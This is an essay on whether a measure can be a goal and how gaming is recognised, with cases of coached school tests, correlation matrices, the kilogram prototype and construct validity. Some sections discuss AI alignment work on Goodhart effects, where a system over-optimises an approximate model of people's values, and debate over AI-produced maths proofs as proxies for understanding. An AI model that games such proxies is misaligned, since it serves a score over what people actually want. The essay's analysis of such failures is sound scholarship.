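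The regress is more awkward for the strict operationalist, even if nobody has tampered with the latest figures. To say that staff gamed the placement count, she needs a further measure as her target. If she stops at placements and says she wants nothing else, she has made the identity claim about placements and can't count creaming as gaming. Alternatively, she can adopt a new target each time someone finds a problem. A manager who moves from interviews to placements to lasting jobs would normally say that she is getting better at finding out whether the office helps people. Unless the manager had the last measure in mind all along, the strict operationalist has to say that the manager's goal changed along with the measures.

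### The ruler and the eye

Campbell's discussion of common sense in science suggests another way to settle disagreements. He uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two lines make one of them look longer than it is. In his version, most people say line b is longer, but eventually accept that line a is longer if they measure the lines with a ruler.

People who compare two lines with a ruler have to use their eyes to read it, so they are rejecting one thing they see because they trust many others. They also assume that the lines kept their lengths during the measurement, and that the warmth of their hands didn't stretch the ruler near one line and shrink it near the other. They believe the ruler because doing so requires them to give up less of what they already believe, but if it were made of rubber, they might be right to believe their eyes instead.

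Campbell applies the same reasoning to social programmes. If the judgements of people who run or use a programme disagree with the official figures, he wants evaluators to treat the figures as suspect until they understand the disagreement. He adds that neither source is infallible, so on this view no measure has permanent authority.

An operationalist can accept most of this, since the investigation consists of more observations. But a strict operationalist can't say that the eye was wrong, because in her view line b really is longer by eye.

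### Two traits and two methods

Campbell had already helped to develop a statistical method for investigating such disagreements. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test score as a mixture of the trait that the tester wants to measure and factors specific to the method, such as a pupil's skill at multiple-choice questions or a teacher's general liking for the pupil. A single test can't show how much comes from each, so they asked psychologists to measure several traits, each by several methods, and to compare all the correlations. They called this "multiple operationalism", in contrast to the single operationalism that they thought dominated psychology.

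Their own illustration has three traits and three methods, but two of each are enough to show the idea. Suppose a school measures reading and mathematics, each by a multiple-choice test and by a teacher's rating, and gets these invented correlations:

| | Reading, test | Maths, test | Reading, teacher | Maths, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, test** | 0.85 | | | |
| **Maths, test** | 0.60 | 0.85 | | |
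| **Reading, teacher** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.85 | |
| **Maths, teacher** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The figures of 0.85 show how consistent each measure is when the school repeats it. The two figures of 0.50 show how closely the test results match the teacher's assessments of the same subject. They are well above zero, so the two methods seem to measure something in common. They are also higher than the figures of 0.25, which compare different subjects measured in different ways, so the test results and the teacher's assessments match on reading in particular, as well as on which pupils do well in general.

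But the 0.50 figures are lower than the 0.60 figures, which compare different subjects measured in the same way. A pupil's score on the reading test is a better guide to his score on the mathematics test than to his teacher's opinion of his reading. Campbell and Fiske wanted measures to pass this check too, but thought most psychological measures would fail it. They also wanted the traits to be related in the same pattern under every method, which can only be checked with at least three traits.

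A simple model shows how the table separates trait from method. Suppose the trait accounts for a share T of the variation in each score, the method accounts for a share M, and the rest is chance. Suppose also that the two traits have a correlation of r with each other, and that the methods are unrelated to each other and to the traits. Then:

same trait, different methods: T = 0.50

different traits, different methods: T × r = 0.25, so r = 0.5

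different traits, same method: T × r + M = 0.60, so M = 0.35

same trait, same method: T + M = 0.85

Half of the variation in the scores comes from the trait, 35 percent from the method and 15 percent from chance. The method's share is the difference between 0.60 and 0.25, because those two comparisons differ only in whether the scores share a method.

The calculations depend on the methods being independent. If the teacher sees the test results before rating the pupils, part of the 0.50 will reflect the test. Campbell and Fiske found a similar problem in a study where staff and teammates rated the character of clinical psychologists. The staff and teammate ratings agreed with each other better than either agreed with the psychologists' self-ratings, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own.

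Real data often looked much worse than the invented table. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but the courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst measured with an activity wheel had a correlation of 0.87, about as high as the correlation between repeated wheel measurements of either one. Hunger measured with the wheel had a correlation of 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box.

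The pattern was even more extreme in the small study of 20 Texas schools, where the state's mathematics scores closely followed its reading scores but not the scores on another mathematics test. If some schools teach tricks for one kind of test and others don't, the test method will account for more of the variation in scores. The table can therefore reveal some gaming that the rewarded scores alone would not.

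### What the measures have in common

Campbell and Fiske wrote that a psychologist's idea of a trait is best represented by what the independent measures of it "hold distinctively in common". An operationalist could adopt this as a definition, so that "reading" would mean whatever the test and the teacher's rating share.

If the psychologist's list of measures is fixed, she has only defined a more complicated score. Suppose schools learn to coach pupils for the test and to charm the teachers who rate them. Both measures will rise, and by her definition reading has improved. Campbell and Fiske would look for another method, and they wanted each method to be "appropriate to the trait as conceptualized". The psychologist therefore relies partly on her idea of reading to choose the measures, so the list can't fully define that idea.

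Green makes this point against psychologists who hoped that multiple measures would save Bridgman's doctrine. If there is no concept apart from the operations, he argues, there is "nothing for the operations to converge upon" except each other. He thinks taking several measures is good experimental practice, but that it makes sense only if they are all evidence of one thing. Campbell and Fiske also acknowledge departing from Bridgman's early position.

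The table doesn't show what that one thing is. A company that trains people to take tests might want to measure skill at multiple-choice questions, whatever the subject. It could use the same table but treat test-taking as the trait, and reading and mathematics as two ways of measuring it. The relevant figure would then be 0.60, so the tests would look like better measures of test-taking than of reading.

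Campbell and Fiske did this with real data from a 1936 study by the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, which compared parts of a "social intelligence" test with parts of an ordinary intelligence test. When they treated social intelligence as a trait, its three parts correlated so weakly with one another that they found no evidence of a separate ability. When they rearranged the same 15 correlations to treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, they found some evidence for comprehension and vocabulary. They concluded that the difference between trait and method is "relative to the test constructor's intent". In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026), Marsh and colleagues still list ambiguity between traits and methods among the obstacles to using such correlation tables.

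Campbell believed that measures are fallible but measure something real, though he didn't think he could prove it. Cecilia Heyes and Barbara Frankel, who edited his last paper (*Evolution and Cognition*, 1997), describe his position as "hypothetical realism". He assumed that science sometimes succeeds in describing nature, and asked how it could do so if that were true.

### Ridgway's doubt

Campbell noted that Ridgway doubted that using several indicators would reduce the distortion. Martin, a retired accounting professor, summarises Ridgway's cases. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, so towards the end of the month they picked quick ones and left more urgent cases waiting. Factory managers trying to set monthly production records neglected repairs.

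Adding a measure of urgency or maintenance would leave workers to decide for themselves when an improvement on one measure is worth a decline on another, which was Ridgway's objection to using several measures. An organisation can avoid this by combining the measures into one score, but then it has to choose the weights. Suppose the employment office gives 1 point for an interview and 5 for a placement. If placing a difficult client takes as long as eight quick interviews, staff will earn more points by doing the interviews. To correct the weights, the manager needs to know how much a placement is worth, which she can't learn from the combined score. Ridgway also described a combined score in the US Air Force that caused tension, low morale and antagonism between crews.

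Ridgway's doubt doesn't apply directly to Campbell and Fiske's table, because they used several measures as evidence, while the workers he described were judged by theirs. But organisations that collect several measures are often tempted to reward all of them, and if they combine them into a weighted total, they have a single target again.

Even so, a second indicator can make gaming harder. Campbell reports that the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, as police left some crimes out and put others in less serious categories. Recording a burglary as a petty theft lowers one figure but raises another, so an observer who watches both may notice. Leaving the burglary out gives the observer no such clue. Whether extra indicators help therefore depends on whether the same trick can improve all of them.

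### No single set of values

Green thinks that several measures need a single thing to converge on. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts on how an AI system could learn what people want, Charlie Steiner argues that people can recognise gaming without such a thing. On the usual account, a person has true values, the system learns an approximation to them, and things go wrong when it pursues the approximation too hard. Steiner calls this account "Absolute Goodhart" and rejects it because he thinks people have no single set of true values to approximate.

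Steiner argues that working out what someone wants always involves choosing a model of that person, for example by deciding which of their actions to count as mistakes. Everything a reluctant addict does can fit both a model in which he wants heroin and one in which he doesn't. Steiner compares such models to the ideal gas law, which is useful under ordinary conditions but isn't a fundamental truth about gases.

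He replaces the usual account with "Relative Goodhart". If a system optimises hard for one model of what a person wants, the result will often be bad according to other reasonable models. Recognising gaming then requires only comparing the models with each other, not with a hidden standard.

Steiner's example of choosing a meal shows the difference this makes. Suppose ten models predict how much someone will enjoy a strange new dish on a scale of 10. Nine of them rate it 2, and the other rates it 1,000. The average is 101.8, far above the 8 that every model gives an ordinary dinner. If one of the models were true, and each were equally likely to be the true one, it would make sense to go by the average and take the one-in-ten chance of so much enjoyment. Steiner thinks none of them is true, so the rating of 1,000 more likely means that the model is being used outside the range where it works.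 He would give the pessimistic models more weight and have the ordinary dinner.

The same idea applies to the pupil who learned 25 test answers. His parents might want him to follow a newspaper, enjoy novels and understand a contract, without a single idea of good reading that combines all three. The tutor's lesson did little for any of these aims, so the parents can object to it without deciding which matters most. The aims might lead to different judgments about practice with similar questions from other tests, and Steiner's account would then give no single answer.

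But comparing models doesn't by itself show which side is wrong. A year spent on novels may look bad under a model in which the parents want high test scores. Steiner answers that people also have preferences about how others should interpret them, which he calls meta-preferences. The addict may want others to treat his wish to stop as more important than his craving. A system also has to use a model to infer these preferences. Steiner admits that this is circular but finds it acceptable.

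One objection to his argument against true values is that something can be hard to infer and still exist. Two doctors can diagnose the same symptoms differently even though the patient has only one disease. The addict may also have two real, conflicting desires. Steiner could accept that, but someone would still have to decide which desire a helpful system should serve.

Steiner's view does not defend the contractors in Texarkana, because they needed a single score to be the whole goal and his view requires at least one other account of what the schools wanted. If he is right, though, people may be able to recognise gaming even if there is no single target that is impossible to measure.

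### The kilogram in the vault

In physics, a measure once had authority by definition. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype kilogram, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures kept in a vault outside Paris. Other countries had copies, which they occasionally sent back for comparison. By 1992, after roughly a century, the copies had gained an average of about 50 micrograms, about the mass of a fingerprint, relative to the prototype.

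A balance compares one object with another, so these weighings couldn't show whether the copies had become heavier or the prototype lighter. By definition, the prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram whatever happened to it, so officially the copies had gained mass. If the prototype had in fact lost 50 micrograms of metal or trapped gas, then an untouched 60-tonne boulder would officially have gained 3 grams.

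Metrologists, who study measurement, treated the possible drift of the prototype as a defect. It seemed more likely that one cylinder had changed than that most of its copies had changed in the same direction. This wasn't conclusive, because the copies were made of the same alloy and laboratories cleaned them in similar ways, so a shared cause could have made them gain mass. Like the overlapping methods in Campbell and Fiske's table, the copies were imperfect checks on one another. The possible drift was also a concern because, if the prototype was getting lighter, physical constants expressed in kilograms would appear to change with it, and few physicists would believe that a law of nature depended on the prototype.

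In 2018 governments voted to define the kilogram by the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Since 20 May 2019 the constant has been fixed at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m²/s. Because the metre and the second were already defined, this number determines how much a kilogram is. The old prototype is now an ordinary weight, and a laboratory can discover that it has gained or lost mass.

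The new definition of the kilogram doesn't name a measuring procedure. Some laboratories balance an object's weight against an electromagnetic force, and others work out the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. A strict operationalist would have to say that these methods define two different kilograms. Metrologists treat them as two ways of measuring the same mass, so when the results differ they look for errors. Since 2021 they have based official calibrations on an agreed average, which is to be used until the results agree well enough to make it unnecessary.

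### Errors and bad definitions

Under the old definition, a laboratory could still weigh something wrongly, for example by forgetting to correct for the buoyancy of air. Dirt was a borderline case, because the prototype collected about a microgram of it a year and the definition, read literally, made that dirt part of the kilogram. In 1989 the International Committee for Weights and Measures ruled that the kilogram was the mass of the prototype immediately after cleaning by a set method. After that, using a dirty prototype was a measurement error. If the cylinder itself lost metal, though, the fault lay in defining the kilogram by that object, not in anyone's measurement.

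The same distinction applies to school tests. Forging an answer sheet causes a measurement error, but teaching students the answers beforehand, as in Texarkana, may not. If it doesn't, someone who defines achievement as the test score can say only that the school chose a bad definition, and they need some standard for judging that choice.

An operationalist can say that a definition is good if it is coherent and useful. The new definition of the kilogram keeps the constants of physics constant, works in any laboratory with the right equipment, and is easier to apply to very small masses. Metrologists could prefer it for these reasons without believing that the old one had failed to match a true kilogram.

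This is a good account of how they chose a unit, but the prototype defined only how much mass counts as one kilogram, not mass itself. Physicists already used a concept of mass in their laws, and they could use it to criticise the prototype. The operationalist would reply that this concept consists of other measurements and the equations that connect them. The kilogram case doesn't settle that dispute.

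Coherence and usefulness can also fail to pick out one definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bridgman's example of a driver who calculates velocity from roadside milestones and the clock in the car. At everyday speeds this agrees with the usual method, which uses clocks beside the road, but moving clocks run slow. If a vehicle covers 8 light-hours in 10 hours by the roadside clocks, its own clock records only 6. Its velocity is 0.8 times the speed of light by the usual definition and about 1.33 times by the driver's. The driver's definition puts no upper limit on the velocity of a vehicle, which Bridgman found natural, but it makes the velocity of light infinite, which he didn't. Neither definition involves an error, and each makes some things simpler and others more complicated.

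Usefulness also depends on what someone wants to do. In *Why Measure Performance?*, Behn (2003) lists eight reasons public managers measure performance, including budgeting, motivating staff and learning, and argues that no single measure suits all of them. The people who redefined the kilogram largely agreed about what a unit of mass was for. In Texarkana, defining achievement as a test score was useful to Dorsett, and the schools could call that a bad definition only by saying what they had wanted the test for.

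## What could a target be, if it is not a measurement?

Suppose the Texarkana schools had told Dorsett that they wanted pupils to read better, and that reading is not a test score. An operationalist could fairly ask what reading is. Psychologists have given several answers, and an AI researcher has added another. A good answer should explain why a pupil who memorised the test answers didn't learn what the schools wanted, and give an evaluator some way to find out whether that has happened.

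### A place in a network of laws

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what psychologists should investigate before a test was published. The usual method was to compare the test with a criterion, another record that people already trusted. For a trait such as anxiety, nobody had a criterion they fully trusted, and checking each criterion against a better one could go on forever. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the alternative in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

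They used the word *construct* for an attribute that psychologists suppose people have and expect to show up in test performance. They thought that one defines a construct by stating the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect it to other constructs, and some connect it to things people can observe. They called the whole system a *nomological network*, from the Greek word for law. The network must include some things people can observe, but no single observation defines the construct. For example, physicists measure the temperature of the sun and that of a gas in a laboratory in completely different ways, but they call both temperature because one theory covers both.

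Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition, but only anxiety explains the results of further studies. In those studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking, and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

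Sometimes the method also gives rough limits on how much of a test's variation the construct explains. Suppose creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, but a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 16 percent, so creativity can explain at most 84 percent of the reliable variation in scores. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, 36 percent is a tentative lower limit.

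The paper discusses coaching, using a distinction from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. When coaching raises a pupil's score, the test is responding to the right thing if his thinking in school also improves, but it has poor validity if only his test-taking does. In Texarkana, a pupil who had learned to read better should also have coped better with unfamiliar passages, written science instructions, and math word problems. If his score rose sharply but he had improved at none of these, an evaluator could conclude that better reading hadn't caused the rise.

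Each of those checks is a measurement, as an operationalist would point out. But the evaluator can discard any of them without changing what she means by "reading", for example if she discovers that the science teacher reads all the instructions aloud. She can also come to trust a new measure more than the observations that first recommended it. Psychologists at first valued the Binet intelligence scale because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding the child back. So a manager who replaces one measure with another can be learning more about the same thing.

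The main objection is vagueness, and Cronbach and Meehl concede it. If laws give a construct its meaning, and psychologists know only some of the laws, then "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is." They describe a questionnaire scale developed using patients diagnosed as psychopathic. High scorers turned out to include hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors thought them unafraid of mental patients. Clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed this, but Cronbach and Meehl challenge the reader to write a short definition that covers both the hunters and the actors.

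Vagueness matters most when people disagree about the network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. A contractor could exploit this by insisting that reading includes recognising passages one has seen before. But Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who alters a network to test the new version on fresh data. If the contractor's kind of reading predicted nothing except scores on the same test, it would be little more than a new name for the score.

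Few psychologists have done the work this account asks of them. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, concludes that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. A philosophical objection is that testing a network's predictions may not be the same as saying what its terms mean. Bickhard, in *The Tragedy of Operationalism*, gives the example of a theory that one mental task takes an extra step of processing compared with another. The theory predicts slower reactions and perhaps more errors, but "an extra step" refers to something that happens in the person and slows the reaction, and nobody thinks it means the slower reaction itself.

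### A cause of the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because heat makes mercury expand. On their account, correlations with other variables may be evidence of validity, but they are not part of its definition.

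This explains what went wrong with the taught answers. A pupil who takes the test honestly gets the answer by reading the passage, while another may have memorised it, so the same score can have different causes. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the processes that connect an attribute to a score. An evaluator in Texarkana could have given pupils the questions with the passages blanked out. A pupil who still scored far above chance would not have been getting the answers by reading. This check requires some idea of what reading involves, but not a second reading test.

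Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden add a caution about individuals in an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. Many statistical models of tests describe differences between people. Even if better readers score higher than worse ones, it doesn't follow that a particular pupil's score rose because his reading improved. To support that claim, a model has to represent what happens within one person. Dorsett's contract paid for gains by individual pupils, so even a secure test that reliably sorted good readers from bad ones would not, on its own, have shown the improvement the schools were paying for.

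One objection is that nobody can prove that the attributes exist. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, accepts the two conditions but notes that in some areas it isn't clear that there is any trait to measure, and if there isn't, no device can measure it. Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests, goes further and argues that nobody can determine whether a test measures a trait accurately, because no anatomical structure corresponds to any proposed trait. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had a similar complaint. He observed that the acid mixture aqua regia has the ability to dissolve gold, but chemists look for molecular processes in it rather than for an ability.

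Skinner's remark is a good reason to doubt that "reading ability" names one thing inside a pupil. It is a weaker objection to the accusation against Dorsett, because the evaluator only has to show that working out an answer from a passage differs from remembering it. She can do that with the blanked-out passages, without proving that there is a single reading ability.

A bigger problem is that an attribute can exist and cause scores without being the target. Memory for the answers also exists, and it caused differences in scores among the taught pupils. By the definition of Borsboom and colleagues, the Texarkana test may have become a valid measure of that memory. To say that the schools' target was reading instead, we have to know something about the schools.

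### What the test was for

On a third account, the purposes of the people who commission a measure determine its target, so the same test can have different targets for different users. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who doesn't care about blocks but has applicants manipulate them, hoping the score will predict something he does care about. Suppose a tutor drills an applicant until she can arrange the blocks very quickly. A factory that wants people to assemble small parts by hand may be getting a better worker, but an engineering firm looking for people who reason well about shapes may be getting someone who has merely practised with blocks. The tutor has gamed only the engineering firm's test, even though the training and the score are the same in both cases.

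If the Texarkana schools wanted the test for something that knowing its answers doesn't provide, then the pupils didn't learn what the schools wanted. We could find out by asking the schools what they want, preferably before the results arrive, or by asking whether they would have accepted an answer key instead at half the price.

But people often commission a measure together while wanting different things. A federal official may want fewer dropouts, a superintendent may want favourable publicity, and a teacher may want pupils to enjoy books. If the superintendent wanted only publicity, teaching pupils the answers served his purpose until the evaluator found out. One could say that Dorsett gamed the test relative to the teacher's purpose but not the superintendent's. That is coherent, but it doesn't settle whose purpose should count in deciding whether the programme failed. The parents had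 no part in commissioning the measure, but it would be strange if that left them with no grounds for complaint.

Hogan Assessments defines validity as the ability to predict the outcome the user wants, which avoids talk of hidden traits. A measure of sales performance, for example, is valid if it predicts sales performance. This works when the outcome is easy to specify. But a school that wants pupils to read well still has to say what reading well is, and it might need any of the other accounts to do that.

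### A hidden variable in someone's model

A target could be a latent variable, which is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. In his essay *The Pointers Problem*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on such variables in people's models of the world. For example, parents see their son turn pages, laugh at jokes in a comic and bring home a test result. They explain all this partly by how well he reads, and they value his reading whether or not they are watching.

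Some invented numbers show how such parents could recognise a worthless score. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that he reads well, that good readers pass the test 80 percent of the time, and that poor readers pass 20 percent of the time. After he passes, the probability that he reads well is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Then they learn that his teacher had gone through the answers with the class, and that a pupil taught in this way passes 95 percent of the time whether he reads well or not. The calculation becomes

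(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5.

His score hasn't changed and nobody has given him another test, but they now have a different explanation for the score. He may still have learned something, but passing is no longer evidence that he did, so they know no more about it than they did before the test.

Wentworth's account also explains why most parents would reject a perfect deception. Suppose someone offered to whisper answers to their son through an earpiece for the rest of his life, so that he always seemed to read well. The parents would like everything they saw, but they wouldn't have what they wanted. They can also trust a reading specialist's opinion of his reading over their own, so they can't simply mean their own opinion when they say "his reading".

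But their model may be wrong. Wentworth imagines people who want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what would count as giving these people what they want. A more ordinary case is depression, which people tend to think of as one condition that causes low mood, bad sleep and exhaustion. Many psychologists think these symptoms cause one another, with no single condition behind them. If they are right, a patient who wants to be rid of her depression values a variable that doesn't appear in the better theory. She would probably be satisfied if the symptoms lifted, and would not be if her doctor merely convinced her that she was cured, but she can't work out from the old model how to revise her wishes.

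Reading might turn out to be like this too, if it is a mixture of recognising words, knowing what they mean and knowing about the subject of the passage. This makes no difference for a pupil who has memorised that the answer to question 12 is C, because he has improved at none of the three. It matters more for a pupil whose teacher taught him the difficult words in the test passages. He has improved at knowing what words mean, and his parents would have to decide how much they care about that.

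### A procedure nobody can finish

An operationalist can also define the target by an ideal procedure that nobody will ever complete. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested treating the average opinion of competent critics as the true judgement of an essay, and one examiner's departure from it as an error. Later test theorists defined a person's "true score" as the average he would get over endless independent repetitions of a test. Since a real person would remember the questions, they had to imagine him forgetting each attempt. This most flexible form of operationalism lets its defender say that a score is wrong, because any recorded score can differ from the ideal one.

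She has to choose the ideal procedure carefully. The pupil with the tutor knew 425 of the 1,000 words on his list, including 45 of the 50 on his test. If the procedure is to repeat that same test forever, erasing his memory of each attempt but not of the tutor's lesson, his average will be 90 percent, and by that standard the tutor has done nothing wrong. If it is to draw 50 new words from the list each time, his average will be 42.5 percent. The school can't repeat the draw forever, but it can give him one new test. Chance would typically move his score by about 7 points in either direction, so a score near 90 would be almost impossible.

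This gives the tutor's critics everything they need when the target is a list of words, but there is no list of everything a reader might read. The operationalist could define reading by a test on all the passages a good reader should understand, marked by ideally competent examiners, but "good reader" and "competent" both depend on the idea she is trying to define.

The physicist Henry Margenau raised a general version of this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Bridgman always meant operations to include mental operations, such as counting, and calculations with paper and pencil, as well as work with instruments. Margenau objected that operationalism is trivial if operations include all of these, and too restrictive if they include only laboratory procedures. Defining a target as whatever an ideal examiner would find rules nothing out, because an examiner with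 unlimited time and perfect judgement could test for reading, wisdom or anything else. Bridgman had originally said that a question has meaning only if it is "possible to find operations" that would answer it. A procedure nobody can run meets that condition only if "possible" means "imaginable".

If imaginary procedures count as measurements, an operationalist can agree with nearly everything her critics say about Texarkana. She could reply that she never wanted to abolish the concept of reading ability, only to make people explain how evidence bears on their claims about it. That demand is reasonable, but it no longer gives her a reason to equate reading ability with any score that a school could pay for.

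### What mathematicians want from a proof

Conceptual understanding in mathematics is a target that nobody has agreed how to measure. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for this understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

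The medallists need to show that solving problems differs from understanding, and also that AI is producing solutions in a way that fails to advance understanding, or sets it back. They have good grounds for the distinction. One illustration comes from a Fields medallist who declined to sign, Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube, and likewise for all higher powers. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

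1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

He discovered that nth powers always lead in this way to a constant row, in which every number is 1 × 2 × … × n. He got nowhere near a proof, so he would have scored zero on a count of solved problems, but he understood the subject much better when he later studied it at school. People can just as easily have a result without understanding it. M. Levent Doğan, a critic of the declaration, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that every mathematician has known a theorem to be true without understanding why.

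The medallists' goal is also older than AI's success in mathematics. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians produce "human understanding". Harris named the same primary goal for mathematics in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* in June 2026, but AI was already making rapid progress by then, so Thurston's remark is better evidence that the goal came first.

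The claim that AI is raising the proxy without advancing the target is harder to support. It makes most sense as a claim about causes. In the past, a person who solved a famous problem had usually understood something new, so the solution was a sign of insight. A program can now supply a solution that no person has understood, much as a pupil can supply an answer without reading the passage. But people can study a proof afterwards, unlike the pupil's answer. Timothy Nguyen, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what the machines produce, as they already do with difficult human proofs. The medallists fear that solutions will arrive too fast, and with too little explanation, for this to happen. They may be right, but they give no figures to support their forecast.

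They do say that after a real advance, mathematicians normally give talks about it, simplify the argument, and ideally produce a textbook version that a student can follow. These steps form a small network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl had in mind, and in ten years someone could check whether problems solved by AI had led to fewer simplified proofs and courses than problems solved by people. The network is loose, since nobody has said how many simplified proofs or courses would be enough.

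Mathematicians also have conflicting purposes. Gowers describes a spectrum from people who value understanding as a means to solving problems to people who value problems as a means to understanding. He refused to sign partly because he didn't want to imply that many mathematicians, including himself, have the wrong temperament. Mathematicians' model of understanding may need revising too. Timothy Nguyen calls understanding "not canonical but relative", and notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups rests on thousands of pages of argument, more than any one person can fully absorb. Asking whether mathematicians understand it may be like asking whether someone has depression, if understanding isn't the single thing that the question assumes.

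### Can an unmeasured target excuse any verdict?

In 1950 the psychologist Anne Anastasi wrote that it was "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. A sceptic could likewise object that people who defend an unmeasured target, as the medallists do, never have to concede an argument. If an AI system produces a proof without an explanation, they can say that it adds no understanding. If it then writes a clear explanation, they can say that real understanding has to come from struggling with the problem. If students learn from the explanation and pass their exams, they can say that exams are only a proxy.

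People can appeal to a target beyond the measurement to excuse bad scores as well as to discount good ones. A teaching firm whose pupils scored badly could claim that they had gained a love of books that no test detects. If the firm had promised only higher scores, lower scores would at least show that it had failed.

Cronbach and Meehl expected this charge. They answered that a construct has to connect with observations by explicit, public steps, and that someone whose predictions keep failing can't go on making the same claim. "Rationalization is not construct validation," they wrote. So a target can lack an agreed measure and still be open to evidence, provided its defenders say in advance what would count against their claims. The medallists did not do this. They could have said, for example, that they would withdraw their warning if students who learned from AI proofs went on to pose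 as many fruitful new questions as earlier students did. Until someone makes such a commitment, the sceptic can reasonably treat the harm they describe as a serious worry rather than a finding.

An official measure of understanding wouldn't satisfy the sceptic for long. If textbooks became the measure, an AI company could generate one for every new theorem. Critics would object that nobody had read them, and the company could accuse the critics of changing their standard. Whether that was fair would depend on what the critics had said before. If they had said they valued textbooks because students learn from them, they would be rejecting unread textbooks for a reason they had already given. But if students did learn from the books, and the critics still rejected them because a machine had written them, the company would have a point.

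Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but notes that universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of publications. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at it. An operationalist could cite those rewards as evidence that output was the goal, just as Dorsett could cite its contract. Departments may have counted papers only because papers are easy to count. But if they keep hiring by the length of a publication list after agreeing that it is a poor guide to understanding, the sceptic will have better grounds for doubting that they want understanding.

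## Do people who adopt a measure as their goal stop noticing gaming?

A university department can count publications for so many years that its members stop asking what the count was for. They may never have decided that publications were the goal, and if asked, they might deny that the goal and the count are the same thing. Whether they notice that they are gaming the count is a question for psychologists, because it depends on what they pay attention to, while the gaming itself depends on what they want.

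Suppose three hotel managers all urge departing guests to give the hotel ten out of ten in a satisfaction survey. Ann knows that this makes the survey worthless, but she wants her bonus. Beth has come to think of the score as the guests' satisfaction, and would be hurt if anyone accused her of cheating. Carl's employer is about to sell the hotel at a price that depends on the score, and doesn't care what the guests think. If Ann's and Beth's employers want satisfied guests, both are gaming the survey, although Beth doesn't realise it. Carl is giving his employer what he wants, though the buyer might consider it gaming. Someone who saw only how the managers behaved with guests couldn't tell these cases apart.

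### Losing sight of the strategy

Accounting researchers call Beth's mistake *surrogation*. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, gave this name to managers' tendency to forget that a performance measure only represents part of the firm's strategy, and to "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". The accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri had earlier used "surrogate" for anything that conveys information about something else, such as a figure in a company's accounts.

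Surrogation can hide gaming from the person who does it, but other people can still detect it. The strategy belongs to the firm, so it remains in place even if a manager forgets it. Beth's head office still wants satisfied guests, and it could discover the gaming by phoning some of them.

Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on how pay affects this tendency. They predicted that managers would be more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several measures of the same aim, and their results supported the prediction. They attributed the effect to attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Beth can't easily tell how happy her guests are, but she can look up the survey score. If her pay also depended on complaints and repeat bookings, no single figure would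 so readily come to mind as the answer.

But paying on several measures would also change what Ann does, because she would earn less by pushing up the survey score alone. A manager who games less under such a scheme may see the strategy more clearly, or may just have less to gain from gaming.

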